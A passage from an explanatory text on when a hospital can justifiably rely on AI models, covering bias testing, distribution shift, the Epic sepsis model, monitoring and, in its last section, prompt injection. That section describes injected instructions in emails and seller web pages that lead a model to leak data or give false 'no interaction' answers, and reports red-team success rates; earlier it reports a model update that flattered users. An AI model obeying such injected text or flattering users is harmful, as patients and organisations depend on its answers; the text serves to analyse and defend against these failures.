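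Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They set three requirements: the scores are calibrated within each group, people with the condition have the same average score in both groups, and so do people without it. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to human judges as well as algorithms, so replacing the tool with a person does not avoid the trade-off.

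The choice depends on whom an error harms. In bail decisions, false positives matter greatly because they may send people to jail who would not have reoffended. In a programme of extra care, the worst error is overlooking someone who is ill.

The pharmacist's decision to check depends on how often "no interaction" is wrong. Suppose the model misses 20 per cent of interactions and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of safe pairs, for all patients alike. If 10 per cent of pairs are dangerous for most patients and 40 per cent for kidney patients, about 2 per cent of "no interaction" answers are wrong for the first group and 12 per cent for the second. The gap in the pharmacy's test could therefore arise even if the model detects interactions equally well in both groups. The cause of the gap would matter to an engineer trying to repair the model, but the pharmacist has the same reason to check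 a kidney patient's answer whatever the cause.

### Testing for bias

The hospital should choose its groups before the test, based on what could affect the model's answers or the harm an error does. For the pharmacy, these might be kidney function, age and the use of herbal remedies. Some combinations of these groups need their own test. Young and Matthews cite Buolamwini and Gebru's study of commercial systems that guessed people's gender from their faces, where error rates were below 1 per cent for lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women. Searching for differences after the test risks finding some that are due to chance. In the pain study, 25 comparisons were significant individually, but none were after correction.

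Each group also needs a large enough sample of its own. Even if the system makes no errors, the test needs 299 questions about kidney patients. A random sample would have to contain about 3,000 questions to include that many, so drawing an extra sample of questions about kidney patients requires fewer questions overall.

The labels also need checking. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* recommends asking whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Pharmacists should ask where the answer key came from and whether its evidence covers kidney patients. If the handbook relies on trials that left these patients out, pharmacists should compare a sample of its entries with another source.

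The hospital can then swap attributes that ought to make no difference, such as a patient's name, and see whether the answer changes. A few precautions keep such a test from misleading:

- **Several names for each group.** One model in the pain study seemed to rate pain higher for almost everyone than for White men. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker.
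- **A comparison with plain repetition.** Answers vary anyway. In the main part of the pain study, changing the patient's identity typically altered answers only about half a percentage point more often than repeating the same question.
- **No accidental changes to the case.** Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that adding a race and sex changed 20.3 per cent of answers to exam questions. But their software could also add a 45-year-old patient to a case about a newborn, so they call the test a stress test, not a clean measure of bias.
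- **The setup the hospital will use.** When the pain researchers ran one model at a different numerical precision and on different software, its recommendations of the higher opioid dose rose by about 25 percentage points.

Kidney function is unsuitable for a swap test because changing it can change the right answer. Swap tests also miss some biases. The cost-based algorithm would have passed a test that swapped patients' race, because race was not among its inputs.

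### Correcting the system or narrowing the task

Relying on a biased system is justified again if a correction removes the cause of the bias and the system then meets the limit on new cases from the affected group. The system has to be tested on new cases because a correction can work for one model and not another. When Young and Matthews removed names, ages and genders from the triage cases, the share of Gemini 3 Flash's scores that changed with gender fell from 11.7 to 0.5 per cent, about the same as when the same case was simply repeated. DeepSeek-V3.1's bias against women also disappeared, but when they put the patients' ages back, it still rated women as less urgent 1.25 times as often as men. Asking the five models to reason step by step made scores change more often in four of them.

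The hospital can subtract a bias from a numerical estimate if the size of the bias is known and constant. For a yes-or-no answer, the supplier may be able to lower the threshold at which the model returns "interaction". The model would then miss fewer interactions but raise more false alarms, so the hospital would have to retest both error rates.

If nobody has reliable labels for a group, or there are too few cases to test a correction, the hospital should exclude the group from the task. This works only if the software can detect the excluded cases, which the pharmacy's software can do because kidney function is one of its inputs. The hospital can also reduce sycophancy by excluding free conversation, so that a pharmacist enters only two drug names and the patient's details and cannot suggest an answer.

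Excluding kidney patients would still not justify relying on unchecked answers for everyone else. The 95 per cent interval for the other patients' error rate runs from about 1.1 to 2.9 per cent, and the whole interval is above the limit. The 18 errors in their 900 answers would cost 9,000, twice as much as checking every answer.

Excluding a group can also create a new disparity. A kidney patient whom the hospital excludes still gets help from a pharmacist with a handbook, and loses only a little time. But if a clinic offers medical advice through a model and excludes Zulu because the model's answers in it are poor, Zulu speakers may get no advice at all unless the clinic also provides someone who speaks the language.

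## Distribution shift and changes to the system

The pharmacy's test covered one version of the model and one set of questions. The 1,000 marked answers remain an accurate record of that test, but they become weaker evidence for the pharmacist if the hospital opens a cancer ward or the supplier replaces the model. The new ward brings a distribution shift, because its cases differ from the tested ones. Replacing the model changes the system itself, even if the questions stay the same.

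### What every test assumes

Every estimate from a test assumes that new cases come from the same source as the tested ones, in the same proportions. Grote and colleagues explain that the success rate on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on future cases from the same probability distribution. Statistical learning theory, the standard account of when such estimates hold, gives no guarantee for cases from a different distribution. The pharmacy's interval of 2 to 4 per cent accounts for chance in which questions the hospital sampled, but not for a change in the questions themselves. Testing the system on a million questions from last year would narrow the interval to almost nothing, but the result would still be a poor guide to how the system performs on questions from the cancer ward.

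Let x be an input, such as two drug names with a patient's age and kidney function, and let y be the right answer. The probability of each combination splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y given x) = P(y) · P(x given y).

Different parts of this formula can change:

| Name | What changes | What stays the same | Pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of inputs | P(y given x) | More patients have kidney disease |
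| Label shift | P(y), how often each answer is right | P(x given y) | Doctors prescribe fewer dangerous pairs |
| Concept shift | P(y given x), the right answer to a given input | Often P(x) | The hospital switches to a stronger form of a drug with the same name |

Covariate shift is the easiest kind of shift to allow for. If P(x) is the share of inputs of kind x and e(x) is the model's error rate on them, the overall error rate is the sum of P(x) · e(x) over all kinds. If the share of kidney patients at a hospital rises, and the hospital knows the new mix of patients, it can recompute the sum without a new test. This doesn't work for inputs that the test left out, because nobody knows e(x) for them. In a field study in Thailand, Beede and colleagues (2020) found that a system for diagnosing eye disease, which had matched specialists in development, could not grade many of the clinics' photographs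 because they were taken in poor lighting.

Language models have the same problem when the wording changes or the material is rare or new. In the stress test by Deb Purkayastha and colleagues, adding patient details changed many exam answers, and the models in *HealMed* were less accurate in Zulu than in English. A supplier's score on English exam questions is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will handle a nurse's hurried note in another language. Questions about a drug approved after the model's training are harder still, because the model can get information about the drug only from the drug database or the prompt.

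Concept shift is the most serious of the three, because it can make old answers wrong without any visible change in the questions. Grote and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where mutations made many early symptoms less useful for prediction. A newly discovered drug interaction is slightly different, because the two drugs were dangerous together all along, so the hospital's answer key was already wrong when it ran the test.

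### When dangerous pairs become rarer

Label shift can change what an answer is worth even if the model detects interactions exactly as well as before. Suppose another invented model has a sensitivity of 97 per cent, meaning that it flags 97 per cent of the pairs that interact, and a specificity of 97 per cent, meaning that it passes 97 per cent of those that don't. The results for 10,000 pairs depend on how many of them interact:

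| | 10% of pairs interact | 1% of pairs interact |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 970 | 97 |
| False alarms | 270 | 297 |
| Correct reassurances | 8,730 | 9,603 |
| Missed interactions | 30 | 3 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 78% | 25% |
| Share of reassurances that are wrong | 0.34% | 0.03% |
| Share of all answers that are wrong | 3% | 3% |

If s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of pairs that interact, the probability that a warning is right is

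sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)).

As p falls, there are fewer interactions and more safe pairs that can trigger false alarms. The overall error rate stays at 3 per cent only because this model is equally accurate on both kinds of pair. A hospital that tracked only that rate would see no change, even though its pharmacists had gone from receiving warnings they could not safely ignore to calling doctors about three false alarms for every real interaction.

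The model's "no interaction" answers are more likely to be wrong where interactions are more common. The model easily met the pharmacy's limit in the wards where 10 per cent of drug pairs interact. If the hospital starts using it in a unit where 40 per cent of pairs interact, about 2 per cent of its "no interaction" answers will be wrong, which is twice the limit.

### What a system is robust to

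Suppliers often describe a model as robust without saying what it withstands. Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote's definition of robustness, as summarised by Grote and colleagues, has four parts. The target is whatever should stay stable, usually the system's performance. The modifier is whatever might change, such as the cases the system handles, and the domain is the range of changes one can reasonably expect. The tolerance is how much the target may change, which depends on how serious errors would be. A system is robust if changes to the modifier within the domain change the target by no more than the tolerance.

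Whether the model with 97 per cent sensitivity and specificity is robust depends on all four parts. Suppose the modifier is the share of pairs that interact and the domain is 1 to 20 per cent. If the target is the error rate of reassurances and the tolerance is anything below 1 per cent, the model is robust, though it would not be if the domain extended past about 25 per cent. If the target is the share of warnings that are right, the model is not robust on any reasonable tolerance, because that share falls from 89 per cent at the top of the original domain to 25 per cent at the bottom. A supplier and a pharmacist could therefore disagree about whether the model is robust and both be right, because they are using different targets.

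Freiesleben and Grote count among the threats to robustness both natural shifts, such as a change in patients, and inputs deliberately chosen to make a system fail. They also include two threats that a test on past records can easily miss.

Shortcut learning occurs when a system relies on a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. A system that reads medical images may learn to use notes in the margin and fail on images without them. Similarly, a model that checks prescriptions for drug interactions could learn to answer "interaction" whenever a prescription includes a note from a specialist. It would do well on records from wards where specialists write notes about dangerous pairs and badly everywhere else. A test drawn from the same wards would not expose the shortcut.

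The other threat is performativity, a shift caused by the system's own use. If doctors learn which drug pairs the pharmacy's model flags and stop prescribing them, dangerous pairs become rarer and a larger share of the remaining warnings are false. The model would then look worse because its earlier warnings had worked. If pharmacists concluded that it was broken and switched it off, the dangerous prescriptions might return.

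### The Epic sepsis model

One widely used medical model shows how hard it can be to separate these effects. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in hospital in the United States has it. Epic built the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance.

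Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospitals, which had not supplied any of Epic's data. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospitalisations, or 7 per cent. The model's AUC was 0.63. It raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18 per cent, yet missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis, or 67 per cent. Only about one in eight hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis. Many of the patients it correctly flagged were already getting treatment, and it picked out just 183 who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

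Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold for alerts, suited to a team that wants to catch more cases at the risk of more false alarms, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. The choice of threshold doesn't explain the result, because AUC covers every possible threshold and a different one would not have raised it. With a higher threshold, the model would have missed more than 67 per cent of cases. The threshold of 6 was also within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8. The point about tuning is stronger, since local adjustment is a normal remedy for a shift between hospitals.

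The fall from Epic's figures to 0.63 doesn't measure distribution shift alone, however, because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and counted it as starting when a clinician intervened. The researchers used clinical criteria close to those of US health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had answered a question less useful to doctors and patients.

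Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then found something close to a shortcut. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan and varied only which of the model's scores they counted:

| Scores counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
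| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85 per cent of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. A model that uses such orders as inputs can score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, a problem researchers call label leakage. Records also contain less information early in a stay, so the model had less data to use. Still, its AUC of 0.47 shows that it did no better than chance before doctors suspected sepsis.

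COVID-19 abruptly changed the mix of hospital patients. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared alerts and patient numbers three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first case. The number of patients fell by 35 per cent, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363. If the hospitals had lost only patients who never set off alerts, the share of patients with an alert would have risen from 9 to 14 per cent. It rose to 21 per cent, so the remaining patients must have been sicker or have resembled sepsis cases more closely on the model's inputs. The study didn't measure whether the alerts were right. Michigan had paused them in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many. This was reasonable even without accuracy figures, because many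 hospitals' procedures for responding to sepsis alerts are designed for bacterial infections, not viral ones such as COVID-19.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital trains on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. It did clearly better than the first version on the same patients, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. But results still differed widely between health systems. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At those settings, 13 to 26 per cent of alerts were correct. A hospital that copied another's threshold could easily get far too many alerts or far too few.

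Performativity was also a problem in this study. The hospitals were already using the new version, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture. The researchers' definition of sepsis included both orders, so an alert could increase its own chance of being counted as correct. The researchers thought the effect was probably limited, because sepsis rates had not changed and the hospitals had previously used alerts from the first version.

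A hospital can avoid the problem by running a model silently before anyone acts on its predictions. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this with the second version in a Massachusetts health system. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three accepted sepsis definitions they used. They recalculated performance every week for more than five months and found no drift.

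Researchers often treat AUC as unaffected by how common a condition is, which is true if the cases are otherwise alike. Their results show that comparing AUCs between hospitals can mislead when the cases differ. Under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, its AUC was 0.89 for all patients but only 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of all the patients had gone home from the emergency department, and most of them were easy to recognise as free of sepsis. A hospital that wants to monitor patients on its wards should therefore expect an AUC nearer to 0.75. Similarly, the pharmacy's sensitivity and specificity may not stay at 97 per cent if the new unit's drug pairs are harder to classify as well as more often dangerous.

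In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, although published tests of it had been available for four years. A hospital that had never looked at those tests therefore had something like a normative defeater, meaning evidence it should have taken into account. Good results from a test on its own patients could have restored its justification for relying on the system, since the first version performed much better in some places than in others.

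### When the supplier changes the system

Epic's second version had a new name, but language models can change without getting one. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update was one of several major ones released under the name GPT-4o since the model's launch a year earlier.

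OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings tend to favour agreeable answers, and the new signal weakened the one that had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI did not announce the update prominently because it expected the effects to be subtle.

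If a hospital had measured GPT-4o's sycophancy that March, its test would have been sound, but for a version of the model its staff no longer used. Successive versions usually have much in common, so a buyer may reasonably expect most answers to stay the same. But the old results don't show which answers have changed, so the buyer can use them only to guess how the new version will behave, not to establish its error rate.

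Answers can also get worse when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report, lists faults that affected several Claude models in August and September 2025. One of them reduced the quality of some answers from Claude Sonnet 4 for a month. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models, including one that sent requests to the wrong kind of server. In the worst hour, that bug affected 16 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. The bugs had different symptoms on each of the three kinds of chip that Anthropic uses to run its models.

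These faults affected business customers as well as users of the chatbot, so specifying an exact version in a contract would not have protected a hospital. The supplier's tests also failed to detect the faults promptly. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. When a pharmacy needs a one-word answer, there is no later text in which Claude could correct a mistake.

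Changes to the harness can have similar effects. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in its programming tools. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the instruction, but a broader set of tests later found a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation. Customers who connected to the models directly were unaffected, so the same model could have given different results in the same week depending on whether a customer used it through these tools.

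In each of these incidents, users' reports helped reveal a problem that the company's tests had missed. Anthropic at first found such reports hard to distinguish from the usual complaints, because each change affected different users at different times. A complaint that includes the question, the answer and the time is much more useful evidence than a vague remark that the model has got worse, because someone can check the complaint and compare it with others from the same day.

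### Monitoring a system in use

Suppose the pharmacy replaces its failed model with one that passes the test, with an error rate of 0.5 per cent on "no interaction" answers, and pharmacists stop checking those answers. The hospital then needs a way to notice when this error rate no longer applies.

The hospital should first have the supplier pin the version, keeping the same model, settings and instructions until the hospital agrees to a change. The software should record the model, settings, instructions and drug database version with every answer. Pinning removes one cause of change and makes the others easier to trace, though it does not prevent faults in the supplier's servers. A supplier that cannot pin a version should at least give notice of each update.

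The software can then compare each month's inputs with the test questions, for example by the share of patients with kidney disease, the share of each drug family and the number of drugs that did not appear in the test. It should also track how often the model answers "interaction". If that rate doubles while the inputs look the same, the system has probably changed.

None of these counts will reveal a concept shift. When the hospital switches to a stronger form of a drug with the same name, pharmacists enter the same two names as before, so P(x) does not change and the model returns the same answer. The right answer has changed, but the software has no record of that. Somebody has to work out the right answers again from current sources.

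The hospital therefore needs to audit a random sample of live answers. As in the original test, pharmacists should work out the right answer without seeing the model's. If they audit only answers that look odd, they will miss errors in answers that look ordinary, and the error rate they find will apply only to the odd ones.

A stopping rule, which the hospital sets before it sees any results, determines when unchecked reliance ends. Suppose pharmacists audit 400 "no interaction" answers a month and go back to checking everything as soon as they find a sixth error. The chance that this happens within a month depends on the true error rate:

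| True error rate | Chance of stopping within the month |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% |
| 1.5% | 56% |
| 2% | 81% |
| 3% | 98% |

If the model is still as good as it was in the test, the rule would cause an unnecessary stop about once in five years. If the error rate jumped to 3 per cent, the sixth error would turn up after about 200 audited answers on average, or halfway through the month. The rule is slow to detect a small rise above the limit, so the hospital should also add up the results over several months.

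The audit is worth its cost in this example. If the pharmacy gets 4,000 "no interaction" answers a month, checking them all costs 20,000. Auditing 400 costs 2,000, and undetected errors in the other 3,600 cost 9,000 on average, for a total of 11,000. If the error rate rose to 3 per cent and nobody noticed for a month, that month's undetected errors would cost 54,000.

The hospital should retest the system before accepting a new version. It can run the old and new versions on the same recent questions while pharmacists continue to use the old one. Because there are only two possible answers, versions that agree are either both right or both wrong, so the difference between their error rates depends only on the questions where they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 12 of 1,000 questions, and pharmacists find that the new version is wrong on ten of them and the old one on two. The new version's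 error rate is then 0.8 percentage points higher in this sample. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this bad for the new one would occur about 2 per cent of the time. This comparison is a quick way to reject an update, but before accepting one the hospital still has to mark enough answers to show that the new version meets the limit, because both versions may be wrong where they agree.

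### How large a difference defeats the justification

A difference between new cases and tested ones defeats reliance only if there is reason to think it raises the system's error rate above the limit. New cases always differ somehow, if only in their date, so if every difference were a defeater, no test could justify relying on a system after the test ended. Statistical significance is a poor guide to whether a difference matters, because with enough data a statistical test will detect a rise in patients' average age too small to affect anyone's decision.

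The hospital can sometimes put a bound on the effect. Suppose new drugs make up a share w of the questions that get a "no interaction" answer, and the model's error rate for the rest is still 0.5 per cent. Even if every such answer about a new drug is wrong, the overall rate is

(1 − w) × 0.5% + w × 100%,

which stays below 1 per cent as long as w is less than about 0.5 per cent. A few new drugs therefore do not defeat the justification for relying on the model in general. A pharmacist who is asking about one of those drugs is in a different position. Her question belongs to a group that the test did not cover, so she has an undercutting defeater for that answer, however small the group is. She should look the pair up.

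When the supplier replaces the model, every answer could be affected. The pharmacists should therefore go back to checking answers after an unannounced update until a retest is complete, even if no one has reported an error. A change in the right answers to the same inputs often affects fewer of the system's answers. If the hospital switches to a stronger form of one drug, for example, pharmacists need to check answers about that drug but can go on relying on the others.

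## Adversarial vulnerability

An adversarial input is one that somebody chose in order to make a model fail, unlike the new questions a hospital's model gets when the hospital opens a ward or starts using a new drug. How often adversarial inputs arrive depends on what that person wants and how hard they try, and the hospital can't estimate either from the model's record on ordinary questions.

Suppose the pharmacy's replacement model still gets 0.5 per cent of its ordinary "no interaction" answers wrong. Someone then tampers with the inputs behind 2 per cent of these answers, and half of the attempts succeed. With these invented figures, the total error rate is

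0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 50% ≈ 1.5%,

which is above the pharmacy's 1 per cent limit, although the model is the same as before. Tampering with just over 1 per cent of the inputs would be enough to reach the limit.

The harm could be worse than you would expect from the rate. The cost of 500 per undetected error is an average over errors that happen by chance, but an attacker can choose the drugs or the patient. Audits are also unlikely to catch a single targeted attack. If pharmacists audit a random 400 of the month's 4,000 answers, they will miss one tampered answer nine times in ten.

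### Average and worst-case error

An ordinary test estimates the average error, but an attacker looks for the worst case. Let x be a question drawn at random from ordinary work, y its right answer and f(x) the model's answer. Let A(x) be the permitted set, which contains x and every altered version of it that an attacker could submit without changing the right answer. Then

average error = P(f(x) ≠ y),

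worst-case error = P(f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ in A(x)).

Suppose an attacker can submit each question in ten versions, and the model gets 0.5 per cent of questions wrong in each version. The worst-case error is 0.5 per cent if the model fails on the same questions every time, and 5 per cent if it fails on different questions in each version. A test that chose versions at random would give an error of 0.5 per cent in both cases.

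High accuracy does not guarantee a low worst-case error. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 500 models on five properties, including ordinary accuracy and adversarial robustness. The properties were largely independent of one another, with a few exceptions that seemed specific to particular datasets.

Researchers can define the permitted changes to an image as all those too small for a person to notice. Text has no such natural limit, because an attacker may be able to add whole pages to a document. Testers cannot try every possible page, so their attacks on a language model can establish a lower bound on its worst-case error but not an upper bound.

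### From altered images to injected instructions

The problem first became well known in image recognition. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that almost invisible changes to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, mentions two later results. Su and colleagues changed a classifier's answer by altering a single pixel, and Ilyas and colleagues discussed cases such as a picture that looks exactly like a horse but a model labels a dog.

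A language model is vulnerable in a different way, because someone who can write in a document it reads may be able to redirect it. The model receives the document's text along with its user's request and its developer's instructions. Developers train it to act on the instructions and treat the document only as information, but it learned this distinction from examples and sometimes gets it wrong.

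TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which users try to override the developer's instructions, from indirect prompt injection, which arrives in emails, web pages, uploaded files or other material the model processes. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text that instructs the model summarising it to send out a company's recent internal messages. Such attacks are especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and take actions.

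An attacker has little chance to manipulate the pharmacy's model as long as its software accepts only names from a list. But if the hospital also lets the model read patients' letters and the web pages of companies that sell herbal remedies, a company could add text to its page that leads the model to answer "no interaction". The pharmacist would see the usual answer and no sign that anyone had interfered.

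### What repeated attempts achieve

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If an attack has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts.

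Extra attempts raise an attacker's chance of success by less than they would if attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan test in which attackers succeeded against that older model 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. Independent attempts would have succeeded about 38 per cent of the time with ten and 99 per cent with 100. Some tasks are probably much easier to attack than others, so many later attempts go to tasks that have already resisted earlier ones.

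The formula can also understate how well placed an attacker is, because it stops at the first success. An attacker who finds a working attack may be able to reuse it until somebody fixes the fault.

### Rates measured in 2026

Developers now publish the results of attack tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The figures below come from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, published in July, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September. Gray Swan's test measures whether text in outside material can lead a model to take harmful actions such as leaking data or making payments. In the coding and browser tests, an attack counts as successful if it works at least once in a scenario.

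| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, no added safeguards | Coding | 200 per scenario | 13 of 40 scenarios |
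| Claude Opus 5, incoming text screened | Coding | 200 per scenario | 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, no added safeguards | Web browser | 10 per scenario | 11 of 129 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, strongest safeguards | Web browser | 10 per scenario | 0 of 129 scenarios |

The choice of attacks matters: GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0 per cent with one set and 27.0 per cent with a larger one. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were tested with different sets, and only GPT-6 Astra had its safeguards on, so the table does not show that GPT-6 Astra is about four times as easy to attack as Claude Opus 5.

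An average over scenarios can also mislead. In a further test, Claude Opus 5 operated a computer through its graphical interface, and 0.54 per cent of 2,800 attack attempts succeeded. All of the roughly 15 successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5 per cent per attempt. A hospital would want to know whether its own task resembled that scenario.

Test results also depend on whether the attacker adapts. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tested models with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to obtain help that the developer has forbidden. Fixed attacks succeeded in at most 0.2 per cent of roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. Nearly all the confirmed successes came from automated attackers that rewrote their prompts after each refusal. Anthropic likewise warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security. Its coding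 test used an attacker that had practised on the same scenarios with earlier models.

*GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI uses to test its models. GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79 per cent of the attacker's indirect attacks, compared with 96.23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also uses this approach to train its models, so the results may be a better guide to how well they resist similar attacks than to how well they resist attacks an outsider would invent.

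None of these rates is the probability that an attack on a particular hospital will succeed. Anthropic's testers could practise on the scenarios and try many times, whereas a real attacker rarely knows the hospital's setup and risks detection with each attempt. But a real attacker may think of something the testers didn't. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would still leave an upper bound of about 2.3 per cent on the success rate, and attackers don't choose at random. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI has conceded that the problem may never be fully solved.

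A newer model may not be better in every respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weak point as text that users paste in themselves. A patient's letter that a pharmacist copies into the model would be one example.

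### Whether a possible attack defeats an ordinary belief

Almost any model will fail on some input that an attacker could construct. This alone might seem to undermine a belief based on the model's answer to an ordinary input, since a slightly different input would have produced a false answer.

Vandenburgh's account of trustworthiness seems at first to support this. On this account, a system is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and reliability is not enough for knowledge. Someone who looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time has a true and justified belief about the time but doesn't know it. Had she looked a minute later, she would have been wrong. Many epistemologists explain such cases with a safety condition, under which a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false.

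Philosophers often state this in terms of possible worlds, meaning ways things could have been. A belief based on a model's output is safe if the output is true in every possible world that is very similar to the actual one and in which the model gives the same output.

Vandenburgh argues that d should measure the difference between situations, not between inputs. If it measured the difference between inputs, adversarial inputs would make a great many beliefs unsafe. Suppose a model correctly detects COVID-19 in a patient's chest X-ray. In another possible situation, the patient is healthy but a hacker has replaced the X-ray with a copy of the first one. The distance between the two images is zero, but the situations are far apart because someone would have had to break into the hospital's records. Conversely, if the patient had stood a few centimetres to one side, most of the image's pixels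 would differ but the situation would be almost the same.

Vandenburgh therefore replies that a remote attacker is not a nearby possibility. People's judgement is no more robust, since a zoo could paint mules to look like zebras and a skilled liar can fool almost anyone. We still know that we are looking at zebras when nobody has a reason to deceive us. The surroundings can change this, as in Alvin Goldman's example of a man driving through countryside full of barn façades. He sees one of the few real barns, and his eyesight is good, but he doesn't know that it is a barn because he could easily have been looking at a façade. By the same reasoning, a model's users lose knowledge when an attack is likely enough where they use it, even if nobody has tampered with the input in front of them.

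Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility is nearby if its probability, given the output, is above some threshold. In the pharmacy with 2 per cent tampering, a "no interaction" answer has a 1 per cent chance of being false because of an attack. Without a value for the threshold, we can't tell whether that is enough to rule out knowledge. If it is, a 0.5 per cent chance of ordinary error might be enough too, and then a pharmacist could never know anything from a model that meets her limit. She could still be right to rely on it, because checking would cost more than it saved. Knowledge is therefore too strict a condition for reliance, but it is still useful to ask which errors are nearby.

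Safety also depends on facts the pharmacist may not know. A hidden attacker, like the blue light on the widgets, may deprive her of knowledge, but her reliance is still justified. She has an undercutting defeater only once she has evidence that somebody could access the input and would gain by changing it.

Two pharmacies could therefore use the same model, with the same test results, and one could be more justified in relying on it. At the first, pharmacists choose both drug names from a list that only a few hospital staff can edit, and none of them would profit from a wrong answer. A news story about altered images gives these pharmacists no reason to doubt the model. At the second, the model reads sellers' web pages, and a seller profits whenever the answer is "no interaction". The same story is a reason for doubt there, because a seller could plausibly tamper with a page in a similar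 way.

An attacker need not have heard of the hospital. If an attempt costs a, a success is worth G and the chance of success is q, the attempt pays when

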